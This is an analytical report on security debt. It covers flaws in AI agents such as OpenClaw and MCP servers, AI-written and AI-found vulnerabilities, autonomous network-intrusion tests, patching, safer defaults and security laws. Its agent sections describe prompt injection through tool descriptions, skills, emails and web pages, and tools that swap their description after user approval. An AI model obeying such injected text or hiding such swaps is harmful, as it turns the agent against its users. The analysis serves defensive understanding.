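Skills also last much longer than servers. Of the skills listed on ClawHub on 22 June, 97.5% were still there on 14 July. A server disappears when its owner stops running it, but a skill stays available after its author loses interest, much like an old WordPress plugin. If abandoned agent software stays exposed for years, it is more likely to be found in a skill registry than in a list of MCP servers.

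### Which flaws are old and which are new?

Most of the flaws in OpenClaw's advisories would have been familiar to a web developer twenty years ago. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of 446, the largest group was authorisation bypass (77), in which someone gets past a check on what they may do. Authorisation bypass, missing logins, missing authorisation and other access-control failures together made up 126, or 28%. Another 31 let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and 30 were command injection.

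Padilla found long-known flaws in MCP servers. One document search tool put the user's search text directly into a database command, a flaw that *Phrack* described in 1998. A parameterised query would have prevented it. His automated tests also suggested command injection on 38 of 414 servers, although he checked only the most serious results by hand. Across all 640 servers, he counted 687 tools that offered to run operating system commands without a login. He compares these tools to the devices that Mirai hijacked, but thinks each one gives an attacker more because it accepts any command.

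The table separates the old flaws from those that depend on a model reading text.

| Flaw | Old or new? | Does the older remedy still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing login | Old | Yes, if it is on by default |
| SQL injection in a tool | Old | Yes, parameterised queries |
| Command injection | Old | Partly, because some agents exist to run commands that the model writes |
| Excess access rights | Old | Partly, because an agent with little access can do little |
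| Approving one command and running another | Old error in a new place | Yes, if the check and the action use the same command |
| Instructions hidden in a tool description or skill | New | No, because ordinary language has no fixed boundary between information and orders |

OpenClaw has the same problem of excess rights as Maria's account in the ERP system, except that an OpenClaw user grants them all at installation. Trail of Bits also found a less familiar version, in which a long-running task could keep using access after the owner had withdrawn it.

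The approval flaw occurs when the command OpenClaw shows the user differs from the one it runs. Operating system programmers have long known that a program should not check one thing and then act on another. In one OpenClaw case, a user who chose to always allow a command was approving only its outer wrapper, so an attacker could later change what was inside.

Hidden instructions are the newest type of flaw. Padilla's automated tests pointed to problems with tool descriptions or definitions on 47 of the 414 servers. A server can also show a harmless tool description for the user to approve, then change it. A malicious skill may contain no harmful code, which helps explain why scanners that look for such code miss so many of these skills. Instructions can also reach an agent through the emails and web pages it reads, the more general form of prompt injection.

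Existing tools often miss even the old flaws when they appear in an agent. Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 of the OpenClaw vulnerabilities. Semgrep caught 21.7% of them and CodeQL 13.8%, even though any warning in an affected file counted as a catch. The scanners look for the patterns of conventional web applications, and agents handle files, commands and permissions differently. With rules that the team wrote for agents, the scanners caught 66.8% and 75.1%. But the team checked 50 of the warnings that these rules raised on the current version of OpenClaw, and only six were real.

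Known types of flaw have returned in AI agents, as predicted. None of these studies compared agents with established software, so it remains unclear whether these flaws are more common in agents.

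## Does AI make old flaws more dangerous or easier to fix?

A flaw in an obscure program could once go unexploited for years, because finding and exploiting it took a skilled person days or weeks and most targets were not worth the time. Language models now do much of this work cheaply. They also add flaws by writing new code and remove flaws by writing patches. AI can therefore raise both the number of flaws found and the number fixed in the backlog formula, and it makes attacks on the remaining flaws more likely.

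### Does AI write insecure code?

In 2025 Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, each of which could be completed safely or unsafely. In 45% of cases the model's code contained a known type of flaw. The models passed about 80% of the tests for SQL injection but only about 14% of those for cross-site scripting. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which cites the 45% figure, adds that newer and larger models did no better. The tested models are more than a year old, so current ones may have improved.

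AI-generated code that people publish looks less flawed. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 files from GitHub whose developers had credited an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 92% of cases. Automated checks found at least one recognised type of flaw in 12.1% of the files. The rate was 16% to 18.5% for Python, depending on the AI tool, and 2.5% to 7% for TypeScript.

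The two results are compatible. Veracode chose tasks in which mistakes are easy to make, while a GitHub file that only formats dates offers few chances to make one. Developers may also have corrected the GitHub code before publishing it, and automated checks miss design flaws.

Neither study gave human programmers the same tasks, so neither shows that AI is worse. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that most security tests of AI-written code lack a matched human baseline. One of the few large comparisons, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), covers more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java. It found that the AI code was simpler and more repetitive but had more high-severity vulnerabilities.

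The number of flaws depends on the amount of code as well as its quality. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a month with one flaw per 1,000 lines, or 100 flaws. If AI halves the flaw rate but triples the output, the team adds 150 flaws a month. Close review could catch many of them, but *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites evidence that developers trust AI output too much, skip the review and rate the code as safer than human work.

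### Finding flaws by the thousand

In April 2026 Anthropic began a project in which about 50 partners used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. Within weeks they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Automated tests had missed one of the model's early finds despite reaching it five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the maintainers have since patched these flaws.

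Anthropic also uses Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, and publishes a running count of what happens to the findings (Anthropic, 2026). This was the count as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
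| Patched by the maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, so the models raise few false alarms. But human reviewers had reached only about a sixth of the candidates. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check. The other 1,862 came from the 6,009 confirmed findings, leaving more than 4,000 that Anthropic had not reported. Some of these duplicated earlier reports, but Anthropic says it also lacked the capacity to report many real flaws.

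Some of those found are very old types of flaw. One was an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a publishing program, that let anyone read its database without logging in.

Other organisations are finding more flaws too. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 newly published vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. AI is probably not the only cause. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability statistics, published records have grown over the long term partly because more organisations can issue CVE numbers. That change is unlikely to explain a doubling in seven months, though.

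### Breaking in for $168

An intruder who finds a flaw usually has to combine it with other weaknesses to get from one computer to the rest of a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can do this in simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the easier simulations, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

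AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
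|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

For the test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A criminal using the public version against a company that monitors its network would do less well.

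Even so, the price changes which companies are worth attacking. Suppose that breaking into a small firm would earn a criminal $5,000, and that a skilled person would charge $10,000 to do it. The attack would lose money, however much security debt the firm had. At $168 an attempt, it pays on average if it works more than about 3.4% of the time. Small firms that were safe only because attacking them was unprofitable lose that protection.

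### How soon do attackers strike?

The most recent figure, from the security company Rapid7, is that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of the flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026), based on attacks against servers that run CrowdSec's software, gives 36% within a day and another 27% within the week.

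Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, seems to contradict both. For the 1,656 flaws he analysed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days.

| Data | Sample | Share within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | Third quarter of 2026 | 71% |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 63% |
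| Heaton | 1,656 exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue | 23% |

Much of the difference arises because the sources date different events. CISA started its catalogue in November 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 shows a gap of at least six years even if attackers used it at once. Its dates also mark when CISA listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. CrowdSec records the first attempt its servers detect, even if it fails. Its figures and Rapid7's therefore better indicate how fast attackers now move, while Heaton's show that attackers keep using old flaws for as long as some systems remain unpatched.

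Attackers were already exploiting some SAP flaws within 72 hours of a patch in 2020 and 2021, but the number of flaws they exploit has since grown. Greig reports Google's finding that attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities published in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, an increase from about 11 a month to 18. Google attributed the rise mainly to flaws that already had patches, and its researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out from a patch what it fixes. AI-built zero-day exploits seem to be much rarer. In May 2026, Google reported the first one it had seen an attacker use, and Google may have stopped that attack before it spread.

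### Can AI write the patches?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI can find and patch flaws without human help in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, the competing systems searched widely used open-source programs into which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and wrote patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 a task.

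Outside a contest, a patch has to satisfy a maintainer who will look after the code for years, which is a higher standard than passing the organisers' tests. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an AI agent announced in October 2025, met that standard on a small scale. Open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes over six months, or about 12 a month, all of them first reviewed by Google's own researchers. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in 2026, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Maintainers also released the 629 patches in Anthropic's count, though they may have written them without AI.

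Those 629 are about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The share will rise, because some of the reports were only days old. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and for each report they have to confirm the flaw, judge whether a proposed fix would break something else and publish a new version. Anthropic now says that progress depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting fixes released and installed.

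Installing a fix takes longer than writing or releasing it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes research by the credit-rating company Moody's in which organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using. If a maintainer needs five days to write a fix and ten to review and release it, and a customer then takes 87 days to install it, an AI system that wrote the fix instantly would shorten the total from 102 days to 97. Cutting the customer's delay to 30 days would shorten it to 45.

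AI might also speed up patch installation, for example by testing a patch against an ERP customer's own programs. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the UK's NCSC, doubts that companies can hand the whole job to AI yet. An exploit either works or fails, so an automated attack gets immediate feedback on whether to try something else. Defenders get no such feedback, and a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

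Cheaper patches could help some connected devices. If AI cut the cost of the hypothetical camera brand's fix from $40,000 to $5,000, the brand might pay for it to avoid bad publicity. But a brand that has closed won't release a fix, and attackers can still use AI to search its old firmware for flaws, so owners of abandoned cameras and TV boxes face more danger without getting any repairs.

### Who gains more?

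People who expect defenders to win argue that a company can scan its own code before release, when a fix is cheapest and no customer has to install anything. In its annual review, published in November 2026, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders because they own the systems and can change them. A British government pilot used AI to find hundreds of potential security problems in live networks, some of them critical. But Chismon, who works at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more, at least for now, because they can automate more freely.

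Anderson's hypothetical product with 1 million bugs helps reconcile the two views. If AI multiplies everyone's testing by 100, the defender finds 63% of the bugs in a year instead of 1%, and the attacker finds about 100 bugs instead of one. At the end of that year, the defender has still missed about 37 of the attacker's bugs, so the attacker is better off at first. After five years, however, the defender has found more than 99% of the bugs, and the attacker finds fewer than one a year that the defender hasn't already found.

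This matches the forecast in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) by Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud. deSouza expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition. Makers leave some of the bugs they find unfixed, customers delay installing fixes and developers write new bugs. The calculation also leaves out these problems, each of which lengthens the transition.

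The data so far fit the early part of that transition. In September and early November 2026, British officials still said that makers were issuing far more patches but attacks had not risen to match. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It published no count, and some of these attackers might have struck without AI, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

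AI makes old flaws easier to fix in some agent deployments and more dangerous in others. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can scan the code with the best models before attackers reach it. The owner of a small MCP server with no login has probably never scanned it. The NCSC warns that attackers using AI can find such an unprotected connection in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

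## Which engineering changes removed whole classes of flaw?

Prediction 5 was that security debt falls when a platform owner changes a default, and that advice to users does little. The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from changes that Microsoft, Google and the browser makers made after 2002. Some of these changes stopped programmers from adding a type of flaw to new code. Others left the flaws in place but made them harder to reach or quicker to repair. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that made the changes.

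### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In January 2002, after a run of damaging worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft already had a team that trained programmers and helped them review their code. Steve Lipner, a security director there, told CODE Magazine that it became clear in late 2001 that this was not enough.

Microsoft sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming, and work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Product teams listed the ways an attacker could reach each part of their software and reviewed old and new code. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how the company turned this into a permanent process that included automated scanning,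 tests with malformed input, and a final review by people outside the product team.

A long pause is costly in the race that Anderson described, but by 2002 Microsoft dominated its market and could afford one. The order also came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, so no product team could refuse. Microsoft published these counts of security bulletins in 2004:

| Product | Period | Before | After |
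|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows row counts only critical and important bulletins. A year later, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gave 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Server 2003, a fall of 61% instead of the earlier 78%. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it was too early for firm conclusions.

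The counts have other weaknesses. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and Microsoft's move to monthly releases in October 2003 may have encouraged it to combine them. The SQL Server and Exchange rows compare the same product at two ages, and people tend to find fewer flaws in old code anyway, as Ozment and Schechter found. The Windows row avoids that problem because both products were new.

The programme also did not remove memory-safety flaws, the most common type in Microsoft's products. In these flaws, a program reads or writes memory it should not access, which can let an attacker run their own code. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites Microsoft's finding in 2019 that they had accounted for about 70% of its CVEs over the previous decade. Programmers were still writing in C and C++, which allow this mistake, and reviewers caught only some of the flaws.

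### The firewall that was already there

Windows XP was released in 2001 with a built-in firewall that could reject unsolicited incoming connections, but Microsoft did not fully activate it. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread between Windows computers through such connections, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited in mid-July, but many owners were using neither the patch nor the firewall.

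Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that most people did not know how to set up a firewall. Within days of the Blaster outbreak, Lipner said that Microsoft would start shipping XP with the firewall on, although he thought leaving it off had probably been right at the time (Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003)). Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on in almost all configurations, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004).

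The following May, a Microsoft manager said that computers with older versions of XP were 15 times as likely to have one of the 20 most common worms, HITB (2005) reported. The difference was smaller for malware in general. Microsoft said that in the first half of 2007 its removal tool cleaned 60% fewer computers running Windows Vista than XP with Service Pack 2, and 91.5% fewer than the original XP. For every 100 computers it cleaned with the original XP, it therefore cleaned about 8.5 with Vista and 21 with Service Pack 2, out of equal numbers running each. The original XP's rate was roughly five times that of Service Pack 2.

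Other changes besides the firewall also deserve credit. Service Pack 2 turned on automatic updates, which the same manager said had made a dramatic difference. Seltzer (2004), in *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall*, expected the service pack's changes to Internet Explorer to matter more than the firewall, though he agreed that a firewall on by default would have prevented much of Blaster's damage. People who install service packs may also be more careful in general. Newer versions of Windows did better than older ones for many reasons. Microsoft later reported that its tool cleaned 21.7 computers per 1,000 scans on XP with Service Pack 1, compared with 1.4 on 64-bit Windows 7 (eWeek's *Microsoft's Security Report Finds Enterprises Vulnerable to Worms*).

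The best evidence for the firewall is that network worms became rare while rootkits remained common. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that computers with Service Pack 2 had few cases of Blaster or Sasser, another worm that spread over the network. eWeek's *Microsoft* reports that those computers still often had rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rootkits often arrive in something the user downloads, which a block on incoming connections would not stop. Blaster returned when people reinstalled Windows from their original discs, because that removed the patch. Two years after the outbreak, Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting about 500 copies a day.

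### Web frameworks that reject unsafe code

Google tried to make it impossible for its web programmers to write certain flaws, whereas the firewall kept attackers away from existing ones. Around 2014, each of Google's large applications, such as Gmail, had tens of cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws a year, according to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024).

Google changed the tools its programmers used. Its database interface now accepts only a special type of text, which a program can build from its own source code or another trusted source. What a library visitor types into a search box is ordinary text, so a program that joins it to a query will not compile. The visitor's text can go in only as a parameter. For web pages, the framework encodes each piece of input to suit the place where it will appear, so programmers no longer have to choose the right encoding. An expert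 must first review any module that needs the risky operations.

Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, reports that hundreds of applications built this way have together averaged less than one XSS report a year. Those that use the safe database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection flaw for more than a decade. The 2024 article gives a slightly higher XSS figure, in the low single digits, partly because Google had exempted some older components. The drop in reports is unlikely to mean that fewer people were looking, at least for Gmail, since Google pays outsiders who find flaws in it. Better testing doesn't explain the drop well either, because decades of inspection and testing had not reliably removed XSS from complex applications, as Bangert (2021) notes in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*.

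Google could do this because it controls its frameworks, databases and shared code repository. Public frameworks now offer similar protection, but nobody can require WordPress plugin authors to use them.

The method protects only against honest mistakes. Kern acknowledges that a programmer determined to bypass it could rebuild a visitor's text one letter at a time from trusted letters. The method also would not stop criminals from uploading malicious skills to ClawHub or a payroll program from letting clerks approve their own pay rises.

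### Why fixing new code works first

Android, Google's phone operating system, contains millions of lines of C and C++. Around 2019, its developers began writing more of their new code in languages that prevent most memory errors, mainly Java, Kotlin and Rust. They left most of the old code alone.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36 (full-year estimate made in September) | 24% |
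| 2025 | Not given | Under 20% |

The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025), the 2024 figures from Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), and the 2025 share from Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*. By these figures, other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, which explains part of the fall in the memory-safety share. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell by 84%, even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024.

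Old code can become safer without a rewrite because people keep finding and fixing its flaws. Suppose a company's programmers add 100 memory flaws a year, and testers and outsiders find a third of the remaining flaws each year. The number found settles at 100 a year. If the programmers then use another language for new code and add only 10 flaws a year, the number found falls to 70 in the first year, then to 50, 37, 28 and 22.

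Google ran a more detailed simulation in which the codebase doubled every six years, flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, and the switch to a memory-safe language took ten years. The number of memory flaws fell even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

Flaws with an average life of 2.5 years decline exponentially, so after five years the share that remains is:

e^(−5 ÷ 2.5) = 13.5%

New code therefore has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, or 3.4 times as many with the longer flaw lifetimes found in a large study of open-source software. Suppose a team can write 100,000 lines in a safe language, and new C++ code would contain one flaw per 1,000 lines. Writing new features in the safe language would prevent 100 flaws, while rewriting five-year-old C++ code would remove only about 14 to 29.

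*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that flaws in open-source packages lasted between 847 and 1,473 days on average, depending on the type of package, and that the average had grown for most types. These findings seem to weaken this argument, but the lifetimes, 2.3 to 4 years, are close to the ones Google used. The average can also rise for a good reason, because if new code brings fewer flaws, a larger share of the flaws people fix will be old. But the argument assumes that somebody is fixing the old code. An abandoned camera's flaws do not become rarer as it ages, because people may find them but nobody repairs them.

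Other changes probably helped Android too. Google did better than its simulation predicted, and suggested that its parallel work to make the old C and C++ code safer may be the reason. Still, developers had found only one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ over the years. Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but even if 50 more were hidden, the rate would be about 10 per million lines, roughly a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

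Adopting Rust does not seem to have slowed Android's developers. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Programmers may have chosen Rust for the easier jobs, though the comparison covers changes of similar size by largely overlapping groups of developers. If the result holds more widely, a company could ship sooner by choosing the safer language, whereas most security debt comes from giving up security to ship sooner.

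There is no newer figure for the share of memory-safety flaws. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the roughly 150 flaws of all kinds that can be inferred from Google's numbers for all of 2024. The two counts may not cover the same components, and the new total is weak evidence about memory safety. AI tools are also finding old flaws much faster now, so the number found could rise for a while even as the number left in the code falls.

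Memory errors are still common outside Android. They make up six of MITRE's 25 most dangerous types of flaw for 2025, according to Better Scientific Software. Coughlin (2025), in *Eliminating Entire Classes of Memory Safety Vulnerabilities in C and C++*, told compiler developers that there is too much C and C++ code to rewrite it all. He recommended using safe languages for new code and rewriting only the most valuable old code.

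### Automatic updates and encrypted traffic

Automatic updates shorten the time a known flaw stays useful to attackers, but they do not prevent any type of flaw. Chrome's background updates reached nearly all its users within three weeks, while many firms went months without installing free web server updates.

Microsoft found that in the two years after it stopped supporting Windows XP Service Pack 2, that version's infection rate was 66% higher than that of Service Pack 3, which still received patches. Some of the gap may be due to the owners, since people who ignored a free upgrade probably neglected other precautions too.

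Central updates also let one mistake spread quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Chrome limits this risk by trying each update on a fraction of users first, though this leaves the others exposed slightly longer to the flaws it fixes.

Encrypting web traffic was harder because nobody owns the web. On an unencrypted site, anyone who controls the network, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or change the pages. To encrypt its traffic, a site needs a certificate, which lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Most owners once had to buy certificates and install them by hand. In late 2015, a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began issuing them free, with software that could install and renew them automatically. In July 2018, Chrome began marking every unencrypted page as "Not secure".

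The share of pages loaded in Firefox that were encrypted rose from about 58% in June 2017 to about 81% in February 2020. The rise began before Chrome's label appeared, so the label cannot explain all of it. Google Search had favoured encrypted sites since 2014, browsers supported a faster version of the web's protocol only on encrypted connections, and many hosting companies turned encryption on for all their customers. We can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed, but several of them let site owners get encryption with little or no work. Encryption protects only the connection, so a fully encrypted site can still have an SQL injection flaw.

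### What training, warnings and advice achieved

Google trained its programmers and gave them written rules long before it changed its frameworks. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) concludes that guidelines and training, combined with testing after the code was written, were "insufficient" to reduce common flaws substantially. This is mostly because even rare mistakes add up when programmers have many chances to make them. In the earlier example of an application with 200 queries, training that halved the programmers' errors would raise the chance of getting every query right only from 13% to 37%, so the application would probably still have at least one flaw.

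Training may still be worthwhile. Microsoft's course was part of a larger programme, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the reviews and the safer settings. Kern based his verdict on Google's experience, not on a comparison of trained and untrained programmers, and he had spent years building the alternative to training. A controlled comparison might find a modest benefit, though it would be surprising if it came close to that of the frameworks.

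Warnings have the same weakness, because they ask users for a decision that most cannot make well. Browsers used to show a dialog box when they could not verify a site's certificate, and Kern notes that non-technical users often could not judge what dismissing it would mean. Researchers who recorded millions of browser warnings in 2013 found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of those about certificates, and Firefox users about a third. The two groups of users may have differed, but Firefox's warnings also took more steps to dismiss. Chrome has since moved its option to continue to a less obvious place, where web developers can still find it.

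### When does a safer default succeed?

For Windows' firewall, Google's frameworks and Android's new code, a safe alternative did the same job, one party could make it the default, and using it took other people little effort. The table shows whether these three conditions held in two of the successes and some failures.

| Case | Safe alternative that works | One party sets the default | Little effort |
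|---|---|---|---|
| Google's web frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Windows XP's firewall from 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PHP's magic quotes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAP gateways in older systems | Yes | No, each customer | No |
| Factory passwords on cheap cameras | Yes | No, many brands | Yes |
| OpenClaw's approval requests | Yes | Yes | No |

Magic quotes failed because they did not reliably stop SQL injection. OpenClaw's approval requests interrupted users too often. A product can meet the third condition to varying degrees, and its maker can sometimes change how well it does so. Microsoft's new firewall was easier to leave on than the old one because it interfered less with ordinary networking.

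Defaults also affect the code that AI models write. YAML is a common format for settings files, and a popular Python tool for reading it has an unsafe option that can run code hidden in the file. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested AI models on a task whose instructions already imported that option. Most of the Python programs used it and were insecure, while the one in five that called the safe version were all secure. The JavaScript programs used a tool that is safe by default. A model will probably repeat an unsafe default across the many programs it writes, so fixing the tool matters more than it did when each programmer chose separately.

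A company that could change a default may have no reason to. Microsoft controlled Windows throughout the 1990s but turned on its firewall by default only after worms had embarrassed the company. Google runs its own web applications, so it bears the repair costs and bad publicity when one has an XSS flaw. A camera brand that will never hear from the victims of a botnet built from its cameras has no such motive.

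## Have laws and liability reduced security debt?

A law or a contract could give a camera brand a reason to change its unsafe defaults. Prediction 5 was that security debt would fall when the law changed who pays, and the three histories gave little support for that. Governments have passed several relevant laws, but most are too new to judge. A rule can also be in force for years without anyone measuring its effect, so the table shows separately whether each rule is in force and whether its effect has been measured.

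| Measure | Who must act | Maximum penalty | In force | Measured effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card rules | Merchants and card processors | Charges under private contracts | Since 2004 | Mixed |
| California's device law | Device makers | No fixed sum | Since January 2020 | None known |
| US federal patch deadlines | Civilian agencies | No fine | Since November 2021 | Faster patching |
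| UK product security regime | Makers, importers and sellers of connected consumer products | £10 million or 4% of revenue | Since April 2024 | None known |
| US Secure by Design pledge | Software companies that sign | None | Since May 2024 | Companies' own reports |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of hardware and software | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Partly, since September 2026 | Too early |
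| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers, sometimes importers and platforms | Compensation, with no cap | From 9 December 2026 | Not yet started |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Makers that volunteer | Loss of the label | No labels yet | None |

### Bans on shared passwords

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime has applied to new connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. Makers may not give every unit the same password or use one that is easy to guess. They must publish a way to report security flaws and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), this statement must include an end date and make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge. But the law doesn't set a minimum length for the update period, so a maker that promises three months of updates complies.

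Before the law, buyers had almost no information about a product's security. *Evidencing the cost of the UK government's proposed regulatory interventions* examined 345 products from 164 makers on retailers' websites and in shops. Depending on the type of product, between 0% and 6% came with information about security updates, and none came with information about default passwords. Repeating that count would show whether the law has helped buyers tell secure products from insecure ones. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a survey of manufacturers for the UK's technology department (DSIT), can serve only as a baseline because it was commissioned before the rules took effect.

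One of the three requirements, a public way to report flaws, has a longer record. The consultancy Copper Horse checks each year how many device makers worldwide have one. The share rose from about one in ten in 2018 to more than one in three in 2024. But it was already rising before the law took effect, and a company can accept reports without fixing anything.

Penalties deter companies only if the chance of paying them is high enough. If ignoring the rules saves a seller £200,000, a £10 million fine outweighs the saving only when the chance of paying it is above 2%. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, groups its published enforcement actions from October 2025 onwards under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected devices. A case about a connected device could appear under product safety, but a seller trying to judge the risk of enforcement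 would have to search for it.

*One Year On*, by the connected-device certification body IASME, credits the three requirements with reducing the ways attackers can get in. That is plausible for password guessing, but the law covers only new sales. If owners throw away 15% of their devices each year, about two-thirds of those in use in April 2024 are still in use.

Since January 2020, a similar California law has required makers to give each connected device "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the home qualifies if it has a unique password or makes the owner choose a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can sue under the law, and no prominent case has followed.

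The password laws may have helped push the largest botnets away from guessing passwords, as Mirai did, especially since a manufacturer is unlikely to build a separate camera for California. But the method is still common, and attackers can recruit devices in any country.

### Europe's rules for hardware and software

Since August 2025, the EU has required devices that connect to the internet by radio to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) goes much further and also covers software. Product Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025), which discusses the planned repeal of the radio rules, notes that the CRA includes all their requirements.

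Only the CRA's reporting duties are fully in force. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The duty also applies to products sold before September, so it covers old devices that the UK law does not. The reporting platform went live that month (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), but three months is too short to show an effect.

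Older disclosure laws give some indication of what to expect from CRA reporting. Starting in 2003, US states began requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states that adopted these laws at different times and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. Some of this small effect may have come from warned customers protecting themselves. CRA reports go to authorities, though makers must also inform affected users.

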